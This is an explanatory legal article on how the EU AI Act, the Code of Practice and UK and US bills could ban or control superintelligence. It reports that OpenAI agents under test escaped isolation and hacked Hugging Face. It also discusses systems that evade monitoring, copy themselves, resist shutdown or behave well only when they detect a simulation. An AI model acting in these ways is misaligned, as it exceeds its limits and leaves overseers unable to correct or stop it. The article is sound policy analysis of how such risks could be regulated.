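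OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at its offices for a total of six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says about 1,200 AI agents were involved. OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their report is therefore a check on OpenAI's account of that week, but not on what the company knew in May.

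Hacking is not on the EU's list, so none of the ten prohibitions was likely to apply. The imagined eleventh item would probably not have applied either, even if the main research model had been a superintelligence, because OpenAI had not placed the model on the market and testing before release is exempt. A regulator could argue that the exemption ended when the models reached another company's servers, since the test then became a real-world one. But the definition of real-world testing describes tests that a company carries out in the real world to gather data, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models away from the real world. Ordinary laws against breaking into computers would still apply, though they may do little against a system that acted without instructions.

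One incident with limited damage is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, but it does show that a developer can fail to contain a system during testing and can take days to notice. It is no longer safe to assume that nobody outside the laboratory is exposed before release, which is the usual defence of a ban that starts at release.

The incident also complicates the case for a ban on testing. OpenAI was running these evaluations to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need. A law that prevented the tests would have spared Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have known less about its models.

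### Banned in the EU, built for export

European companies can also build a prohibited system and sell it outside the EU. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, complain that companies in the EU profit from human rights violations abroad in this way. They list this among several gaps that legislators ignored when adding the two newest prohibitions.

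The criticism follows from the definitions. Suppose a company in Lyon builds an emotion recognition tool for offices and sells it only outside Europe. Its development work is exempt, and it has not supplied the EU market. The Act could still apply if someone used the tool's output in the EU, but an employer on another continent who monitors its own local staff would have no reason to send the output there.

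EDRi objects on moral grounds, based on who suffers from the export of such tools. Superintelligence would also raise a practical objection. A European company could build the system in Europe, with European chips and electricity, and comply with Article 5 by handing it to a customer abroad. People in the EU would face much the same risk as if the company had released the system at home.

### What a development ban would have to change

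Legislators could add development to the acts that the new item forbids, since the items do not all have to forbid the same acts (the one on live facial recognition forbids only use). They would also need to exclude the new item from the exemption for scientific research and from Article 2(8), which would otherwise keep development outside the Act. They could borrow the wording of the open-source exemption, which applies "unless" a system falls under Article 5, but they would have to limit it to superintelligence to avoid banning research on the other ten practices.

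The item would also have to cover models. Training produces a model, and a company could have an extremely capable one before building any product around it.

The Act also does not cover companies that only train models. Such a company is not a provider, because a provider must also place a system or model on the market or put a system into service, and it is not a deployer either. Article 5 names neither role, and PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* concludes that it binds anyone who supplies a prohibited system or puts it into service, whether or not they do so under their own name. That helps a little, but Article 2(1) lists the people to whom the Act applies, and someone who only develops AI is not among them. Legislators would have to add developers located in the EU. This would also close the export gap for superintelligence, since building the system would be illegal wherever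 the customer was.

The Act would still not apply to a project outside the EU until the project supplied the EU market or people in the EU used its output. The military exemption would be the hardest to remove, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A ban on development might also be hard to justify under the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which is the legal basis for most of Article 5.

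There are good reasons to keep the research exemption for AI other than superintelligence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of scientific research, and the legislators wanted the Act to support innovation. If developers had to comply with the Act from the first experiment, a small company might need a lawyer before it knew whether its idea worked. The European Commission also argues that early research is essential for making systems safe before they reach the market. Researchers cannot learn how AI manipulates people, or how to prevent it, without building manipulative systems.

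The safety argument partly applies to superintelligence too. Scientists are unlikely to reach the consensus on safety that the Statement on Superintelligence requires unless they can run experiments. Most of those experiments could use less capable systems, which an exception limited to superintelligence would not affect. Systems close to the threshold are the difficult cases, because developers may not know whether a system is superintelligent until they have trained and tested it.

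For these cases, legislators could adapt the Act's rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions. Under those rules, as the European Commission described them before the AI Omnibus, a company must submit a plan to the authority, the test can last six months and be extended once for another six, and officials may inspect it unannounced. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved. For a system that might turn out to be a superintelligence, the authority would have to explicitly approve the plan, and do so before training rather than before the test.

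## The 2026 ban on nudification systems: forbidding a system that lacks safeguards

Unlike the older eight prohibitions, the two that the EU added in 2026 cover a provider that just leaves out safeguards, even if it doesn't want anyone to misuse its system. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect developers to lose control of it by accident, so this kind of clause might be a better model for them than the bans on manipulation or social scoring.

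### What the two items cover

Nudification tools use AI to undress people in photographs. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates their rise to 2017 and reports that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times. More recently, the problem spread to Grok, the general-purpose chatbot built into the social network X. Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025, and *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the large number of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls that followed. A ban on apps designed to undress people would not have covered Grok, because it has many other uses.

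Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person. The person must have freely and explicitly consented to the system generating or altering the material, so consent to the original photograph is not enough. El Derecho's *En vigor la prohibición europea de generar 'deepfakes' sexuales y pornografía infantil* (2026) notes that the ban applies even if nobody publishes the result.

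The legislators explained the two items in recitals. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the recitals as negotiators agreed them in May, and the final regulation renumbers them. In these recitals, "realistic" describes how the person is depicted, not the scene. A lifelike nude of a real politician on the moon would count as realistic, but a cartoon would not. The ban also excludes medical images and clothing try-on apps that expose nothing. Brightening an existing intimate picture is also legal, because it neither exposes more of the person nor changes the sexual activity.

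Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 directive defines it. The ban applies regardless of consent, and even if the material is wholly synthetic. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, explains that AI can now produce such images without starting from a photograph of a child. The ban has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence. The recitals give as examples police investigations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system break its rules.

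### Two ways for a provider to break the ban

Article 5(1a), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, limits both items. Placing a system on the market or putting it into service is illegal in only two cases.

In one case, the system is intended to produce the forbidden material. An app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph clearly qualifies, since under the Act a system's intended purpose depends partly on its sales materials. A provider may still offer a system for making intimate images of consenting adults, but under the recitals, the system should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

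The other case covers systems with a different purpose, which are banned only if they meet two conditions. First, the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the forbidden material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification. Second, the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct any observed or reported misuse.

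Suppose a company sells a photo editor that lets people try on clothes. The company can easily foresee that some users will ask it to remove the clothes. If testers who type that request keep getting realistic nudes, the outcome is also reproducible, and typing a request is not a technical modification. The company therefore breaks the law by releasing the editor without safeguards, even if its terms of use forbid such pictures. Based on the clause's wording, an authority does not seem to need a victim in order to act. If the company adds safeguards that work, the same editor becomes legal.

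### The narrower rule for deployers

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to produce the forbidden material, so accidental results do not count. This applies whether the system lacked safeguards, the deployer got around them, or the system was lawful and intended for something else. An advertising agency could use the unprotected photo editor for pictures of shoes without breaking Article 5, even though the company that supplied the editor broke it.

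The rule on use also seems to leave out private individuals, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would probably not break Article 5, but he might well commit a crime, and the recitals leave criminal law untouched.

### How good the safeguards have to be

The recitals list measures a provider could take: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting how people use the system, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. These are examples, so a provider does not have to adopt all of them.

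Under the recitals, preventive measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they "align with the state of the art" and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider therefore can't rely on industry-standard measures that don't work. This test is looser than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the outcome. A filter that stopped 999 of every 1,000 forbidden requests might sufficiently reduce the likelihood, but it would let through 1,000 images if users made a million such requests. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether that is reliable prevention.

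The provider also has to account for foreseeable attempts to defeat the safeguards, such as rephrasing a request to get past a filter. It does not have to prevent everything someone could do by substantially rebuilding the system.

When a provider learns that people have got around its safeguards, it must correct the problem as far as is reasonable. What is reasonable depends partly on how it released the system. A company that runs its system through a website can monitor misuse and quickly change a filter, but one that has published its system for anyone to download cannot repair the copies on other people's computers. The recitals mention open-source releases for this reason, and they appear to call for less correction from those providers after release. Those providers must still take reasonable precautions beforehand.

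### A ban on systems, but not on capabilities

Some politicians have described the amendment as a ban on technology. Entrevue quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped design it, as saying that instead of reprimanding platforms "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Act forbids the tools that make this abuse possible, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian report on the start of the ban.

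That is true of apps built for the purpose, but not of general image generators. The recitals state that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images, video and audio. El Derecho concludes that ChatGPT, Gemini and similar systems remain legal as long as their providers build in adequate protections.

Article 5(1a) mentions "capabilities" only as one of several features that can make the forbidden outcome foreseeable. A capability-based prohibition would make a photo editor illegal for as long as it could produce realistic nudes of real people, whereas Article 5 makes it illegal only if it also lacks adequate safeguards. A provider could comply by removing the capability, for instance by deleting all nude pictures from the training data, or by keeping it and blocking requests for such images.

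Campaigners can therefore cite the 2026 amendment to show that the EU now bans some systems because of what they will foreseeably do without safeguards. This precedent is useful, but it does not prove that the EU has begun to ban dangerous capabilities.

### The complaint about vagueness

In April 2026, while legislators were still negotiating, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich. AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but wanted it to cover only systems without adequate safeguards, mainly because providers can hardly ever guarantee that nobody will get around their protections, and users share new ways to do so in online forums. It also argued that holding a company liable for every conceivable use of its product would create significant problems, and warned that overregulation could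 harm open-source AI development.

They also wanted the person who removes a protection to be liable. If a developer takes someone else's model, strips out its safeguards and builds an undressing app, Article 5 should apply to the new app and its maker instead of to the original provider. The final text partly does this by excluding outcomes that require significant technical modification, but it does not define how much modification is significant. A developer can sometimes remove a model's refusals with a little extra training, and a court could reasonably see that as either a minor adjustment or a new system.

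Seck and Maier complained in March that the proposals gave too little detail on which safeguards would suffice. The recitals have since added examples and the test of adequacy, but no success rate or required testing method. Some vagueness is sensible, because a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date and companies would have little reason to do more than it required. But a provider still needs to know before release whether its product is legal, especially when a mistake can bring a large fine. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue, expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about protective measures. Companies could do so even under an imprecise standard.

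The Commission may soon make the standard more precise. On 2 December 2026, the day the bans began to apply, it published draft guidelines on how they work and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The new guidelines will complement the Commission's earlier ones on Article 5 and, like them, will not bind the Court of Justice, so a provider that follows them could still lose in court.

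### The same clause for loss of control

A drafter could keep the structure of this ban and replace the outcome with loss of human control. It would then be illegal to place an AI system on the market or put it into service if that outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. The drafter would have to define loss of control. One possible definition is that the system continues to act after the people responsible for it have tried to stop it, or gets around limits they have set. This would need narrowing, since it would also cover an ordinary program that freezes and does not respond to the "stop" button.

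This clause would cover some cases that the manipulation ban misses. A system that uses a software flaw to give itself administrator rights deceives nobody, but it still gets around its limits. The clause would also avoid the argument over whether superintelligence means outperforming people at most tasks or at essentially all of them. But it would ban some much weaker systems and allow a superintelligence with good enough safeguards.

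The ban's rule for deployers would not transfer well to loss of control, because it depends on the deployer's purpose, and hardly anyone uses a system in order to lose control of it. The people most likely to cause an accident would be using a poorly protected system for something legitimate, and the nudification ban deliberately does not cover such users. A clause on loss of control would instead have to forbid deployers to run a system they know lacks adequate safeguards.

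The word "misuse" would also need to change. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This could cover an AI agent that causes another to act outside its purpose. But it would not cover a system that evades its limits while doing the job its owner gave it, because nobody has used that system outside its intended purpose.

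### Reproducing the outcome without causing it

An inspector can test the photo editor without harming anyone by giving it the same request a hundred times, with a picture of a colleague who has consented, and counting how often it produces a nude. But a test that reproduced a real loss of control would cause what the law is meant to prevent. Isolating the system reduces this danger but does not remove it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in isolation broke into Hugging Face.

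Testers can look for warning signs instead. In a simulated company network, they can check whether a system switches off its monitoring, copies itself to another machine or ignores an order to stop. They can repeat the simulation as often as they like, so a clause that named this behaviour as the forbidden outcome would be much easier to enforce than one that referred only to loss of control.

The results could still mislead, because a very capable system might recognise the simulation and behave well until it is released. A failure could also be too rare to reproduce. If a photo editor produced a forbidden image once in 100,000 requests, an authority might reasonably decide that the outcome was not reproducible and take no action against the provider. But a superintelligence that escaped at that rate would probably do so soon after release, because customers would give it far more than 100,000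 tasks.

It would be safer to drop "reproducible" and require only that loss of control be reasonably foreseeable. But without repeatable tests, authorities would depend more on expert predictions. After the Hugging Face incident, a provider would struggle to argue that a capable agent's escape from a test environment was unforeseeable. The provider could still dispute that a future system would escape for good, and many experts would support that position.

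### Who judges the safeguards

The nudification ban does not require anyone to approve a system before release, so the provider is the first to judge whether its system complies. Article 5 does not require providers to prove that their systems meet the safety standards, although Euronews (2026) reported in May that all providers would have to do so by 2 December. The recitals do require safeguards to work "demonstrably", so a provider under investigation would be wise to have test results ready.

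An authority can examine the system afterwards. For the largest developers, this would often be the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The recitals make the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The recitals also call for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, which it would need to judge whether anyone could contain a superintelligence.

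Judging safeguards after release works tolerably well for nudification. If a provider's filter turns out to be poor, victims suffer real harm, but the authority can order improvements and prevent more of it. After a loss of control, the authority might have no chance to correct the failure. The drafter of a superintelligence ban would therefore do better to require prior authorisation, as the rules on live facial recognition normally do.

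The "state of the art" is also a weaker standard for superintelligence than for image generators. Engineers have plenty of experience with image filters and can compare a provider's results with its competitors'. Nobody has contained a superintelligence, so the state of the art would consist of methods that had worked on weaker systems.

### When no safeguard is good enough

The article does not say what happens if no adequate safeguard exists. Read literally, it still makes the system illegal, because the test is whether the system has adequate safeguards, not how hard the provider tried. A provider could reply that the law requires only "reasonable" measures and that no company can reasonably be expected to do more than is technically possible.

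The question rarely matters for nudification, because the provider can always fall back on the crude safeguard of refusing to edit any picture of a person. The editor then loses some customers but keeps its other features. The equivalent safeguard for a system that nobody can reliably control is not to run it. The literal reading would therefore ban all supply and use of a superintelligence until the technical problem was solved, while the lenient reading would allow a company to release it with the best protections available, however poor.

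Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that the law should not ban systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. This leniency is convincing for image generators, but a superintelligent system might itself try to bypass its safeguards. It could work on the problem continuously, with more skill than the engineers who built the safeguards.

The duty to correct misuse would give little protection either. A provider can tighten a filter after the first complaint, but it may be unable to recall a system that has copied itself elsewhere. The leniency towards open release would be particularly risky here, because a provider cannot switch off every copy of a system it has published. It would therefore need stronger safeguards before release.

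A clause meant to stop superintelligence would have to explicitly address the case where no available safeguard reliably prevents loss of control. It could state that the system remains illegal in that case, however much the provider has spent on safeguards.

### Would the ban lift once a system is safe?

With that addition, the clause would come close to the first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, which would keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe and controllable. But the ban would lift for one system at a time. A company with adequate safeguards could release its system even if most scientists remained unconvinced and its competitors lacked comparable safeguards. The ban could also return if someone found a new way around those safeguards. The clause would leave out the statement's second condition, public support. And like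 the other items in Article 5, it would allow a company to build and test the system first, unless legislators also changed the exemptions for research and development.

The biggest difference is that the statement would forbid superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe, while the nudification ban leaves a general-purpose system legal unless the forbidden outcome is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate. If a superintelligence ban used the same test, a company that persuaded an authority that loss of control was not reasonably foreseeable would not have to discuss its safeguards.

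Legislators could reverse this by presuming that loss of control is foreseeable in any system above a certain capability level and requiring the provider to prove that its safeguards work. They would then need a way to measure capability, which Article 5 does not provide.

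## The Act's own capability rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act does measure capability outside Article 5. Chapter V, on general-purpose AI models, uses capability to decide which models pose systemic risk and therefore which providers have extra duties.

### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act relies on technical tools such as benchmarks to establish this. It doesn't specify any task that the model must be able to do, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a more capable model.

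The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10²⁵ is ten trillion trillion of them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training on this scale costs tens of millions of euros. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text that Osborne Clarke updated after the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026.

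A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act's recitals, providers are expected to know whether a model will reach the threshold before they finish developing it, because training takes so much planning. The provider may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), that argument must be based on what the model can do. If the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

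The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. They include the amount of training computation, the size or quality of the training data, and the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it must give new reasons.

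The Commission can change the threshold, add benchmarks and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, a rule that the law authorises it to adopt on its own. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament or the Council can then block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission cannot use delegated acts to change the list of prohibited practices in Article 5.

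### What the provider has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. Providers of open-source models are excused from some of the paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk.

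Chapter V probably fills only part of the biggest gap in the prohibited list. Article 55 covers risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. However, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that the exemption for work before release applies here too. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for such work. A company that plans to sell a model in the EU therefore has to consider the risks of developing it, while one that never intends to release its model probably does not.

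### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details these duties. Independent experts drafted it, including Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence a few months later. The chairs and vice-chairs call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

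According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that sign the Code must always assess four risks. These match the Commission's examples of systemic risk and include loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It might result from a model copying itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, or creating and improving other AI models by itself. Anyone drafting a ban on systems that escape control could borrow this description.

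For each of the four risks, a signatory has to define measurable capability tiers, with at least one above the model's current level. For loss of control, one tier might be doing a junior AI researcher's work unaided, and the next might be running a whole research project. The signatory has to outline the protections each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests have missed something or its safeguards fail.

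A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market, and then repeat the assessment. This is probably the closest the EU's rules come to requiring a company to stop developing a model. But the full assessment is compulsory only before release and after certain later changes. During training, the company can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of computation.

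The main weakness of this commitment is that each company sets its own criteria. It has to justify them to the AI Office, but the Code sets no limit on risk that applies to every company. If two companies got the same test results, one could stop and the other continue, and both would comply with the Code. A company that believed its superintelligence was safe could go ahead, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would not leave that judgement to the company.

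Other parts of the Code would help an authority enforce a ban. Before release, the provider has to tell the AI Office how it uses the model to develop other models and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. This could reveal a company that was using AI to build a much more capable successor. The security rules count a model that copies itself out of secure storage as an insider threat, along with spies and disgruntled employees. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. It asks companies to consider where current research trends are leading, which is the kind of forecast the case against superintelligence depends on.

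### Taking a model off the market

Since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, the Commission has been able to request that a model's provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are stronger than the word suggests, since the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* treats them as a way of enforcing the Act.

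If the scientific panel suspects that a model already on sale can evade its developer's monitoring, it can alert the AI Office, which can demand documents from the company. The AI Office can then test the model itself or have independent experts do it, with access to the source code if necessary. If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to mitigate the risk. It can also close the case by making commitments that the company offers binding, or have the model taken off the market.

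For customers in the EU, a withdrawal would have much the same effect as a ban, but the legal position of companies is different. A prohibition applies to everyone from its starting date, and a company breaks it even if no official has noticed. Under Article 93, the Commission has to find the problem and choose to act, and until then a provider that fulfils its duties can legally sell the model. The decision also affects only that provider, so a competitor could keep selling an equally dangerous model until the Commission acted against that company too.

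A bigger gap for superintelligence is that restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern supply to others, and Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run or shutting down a model in the company's own data centre. The Commission could try to do either by requesting mitigation, but it would have to evaluate the model first. The company could object that Chapter V did not apply because the model had never reached the market.

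### How far 10²⁵ is from superintelligence

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, has identified 33 models that it estimates reached 10²⁵ operations, and another 22 that may have. None of these models is a superintelligence. Epoch's list ends in mid-2025, so the current number is almost certainly higher. The 33 include three video generators and OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and is at about twice the threshold. The largest is Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 46 times the threshold.

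The threshold works reasonably well for deciding which providers must test and document their models, because a provider whose fairly harmless model is included loses only some time and money. A ban with the same threshold would have outlawed many of the best-known chatbots.

Setting the boundary at 10²⁶ would not solve this for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The projection is very uncertain, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528 models. For the existing threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to raise their thresholds over time or cope with many models.

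### The same capability for less computation

Developers also find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/3ᵗ operations after t years, or a ninth as many after two years.

Suppose training the first superintelligence would take 10²⁸ operations, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the EU banned training runs of that size or larger. Two years later, a company could legally train an equally capable model with about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. After a little over six years, it would need only 10²⁵, the current threshold for systemic risk.

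To keep banning the same capability, legislators would have to cut the threshold to a ninth of its level every two years. But the Commission wants the systemic-risk threshold to single out the most advanced models. That would probably require raising it, because the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year in Epoch's median scenario, so the same threshold cannot serve both purposes. The falling threshold for a ban would also cover more and more ordinary models, because developers would be using more computation to train them.

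Training computation is also an incomplete measure of capability, because some models give better answers by doing more computation when they respond. This is why Epoch AI could not estimate the training computation of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores. For other models, estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An authority would therefore need the company's own records to know whether a model had exceeded a ban's limit, and a company near that limit would have a strong incentive to undercount.

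A threshold based on computation still has the big advantage that a company can estimate how much a training run will use before starting it. Legislators could therefore use the threshold to decide which training runs need prior approval, and ban a model only if tests showed it was too capable. They would have to set the threshold well below what a superintelligence might need, and lower it as training became more efficient.

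### Whether the ban belongs in this chapter

Chapter V already has much of what a superintelligence ban would need. It covers models and has a procedure for assessing their capabilities. The Code of Practice lists loss of control as a risk that providers must always consider. The Commission alone enforces the chapter, through the AI Office, which is likely to know the leading models better than most national authorities. The Commission could also update technical thresholds without new legislation.

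The argument for using Article 5 as the model is that Chapter V contains no absolute limit. Legislators wrote Chapter V on the assumption that a provider may continue once it has dealt with the risk, but they decided in advance that the practices in Article 5 are unacceptable. The European Commission's web overview, *AI Act*, says the EU bans systems that are "a clear threat to the safety, livelihoods and rights of people". Superintelligence fits that description more easily than it fits recital 28, which is about people misusing AI, but the overview has no legal force. Breaches of Article 5 also carry the Act's highest fines.

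This is an accurate account of Chapter V as it stands, but it doesn't prove that a ban has to go in Article 5. Legislators could ban training models above a certain capability in Chapter V, and the rule would be just as binding. In either place, they would have to change the exemptions for research and development. The most practical solution is probably to put the ban in Article 5, where companies already look for prohibitions, and leave measurement and supervision to Chapter V. Legislators would then need to limit the Commission's power to adjust thresholds, because otherwise it could in effect lift the ban by raising them.

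A ban would also need a definition of superintelligence. The Act's term "high-impact capabilities" would not work, because it is based on comparing models with one another, while superintelligence is a comparison with humans. The most advanced model has high-impact capabilities by definition, however limited it is, so a ban based on that term would always forbid the best model available. The tiers in the Code of Practice are more suitable because they can describe a fixed level of ability, but each company currently chooses its own tiers.

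## How bills against superintelligence define what they ban

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced separate bills to ban superintelligence. Both bills would forbid development itself, which Article 5 does not, so they show what an eleventh item on Article 5's list might have to contain. The two bills define superintelligence quite differently.

### The British bill: a threat to the state

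Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, had drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details here come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The version before Parliament may differ in places, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes an almost identical definition from it.

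Under that definition, an AI system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence, so one that outdid every mathematician and novelist would be legal if it could not threaten those institutions. The ban might also cover a program that did nothing except break into computers, if it could shut down the police's communications.

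This definition is broader than Sobel's description to Parliament of an entity "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". It includes none of those features. It also seems broader than the definition in an earlier amendment that Sobel promoted. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system would apparently have had to be capable of all three.

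The bill makes it a crime to intentionally develop, deploy or operate such a system, to develop one through "reckless disregard" of the risk, or to help someone else develop one. Since no superintelligence exists yet, much of the bill is about precursors, the things a developer would need or achieve on the way to building one.

Computing power is one precursor. The government could require major suppliers to record who buys it, how much they buy and for what purpose, if known. The bill also lists four skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring enough money to pay for staff or infrastructure, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid materially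 improving these skills.

The last precursor is automated AI research, meaning work to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it shapes the research's goals or methods without a human approving them before each material stage. Intentionally pursuing automated AI research would carry the same maximum sentence as building a superintelligence.

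The Home Secretary would be the regulator and could delegate enforcement to another public body. Inspectors could test a company's system without letting the company watch the test or keep the results, which would make it harder to train a system to pass. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no law.

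An individual could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and add a daily fine if the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate the model, training data and hardware involved, and order them destroyed unless investigators needed them.

The bill is very unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members rarely pass without government support. Parliament scheduled the next debate, the second reading, for 13 November, but a news search found no report of that debate.

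### The American bill: better than humans at most things

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Between those dates, they changed how they described what it would ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the announcement, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some chatbots on sale that day arguably qualified, since they match people at a broad range of tasks. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains" and drops the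 words about easy modification. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. That alternative is close to the British definition.

News reports differ on which acts the bill forbids. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing a superintelligence. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds possessing and funding one. According to HK01, the bill also bans systems that show certain warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and improving themselves. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* adds trying to deceive people to these signs, and reports that Casar calls self-improvement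 "AI building AI".

The bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems, including many far short of superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have to stop training, modifying or fine-tuning these systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and the department's approval to release it. The department could also have a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled.

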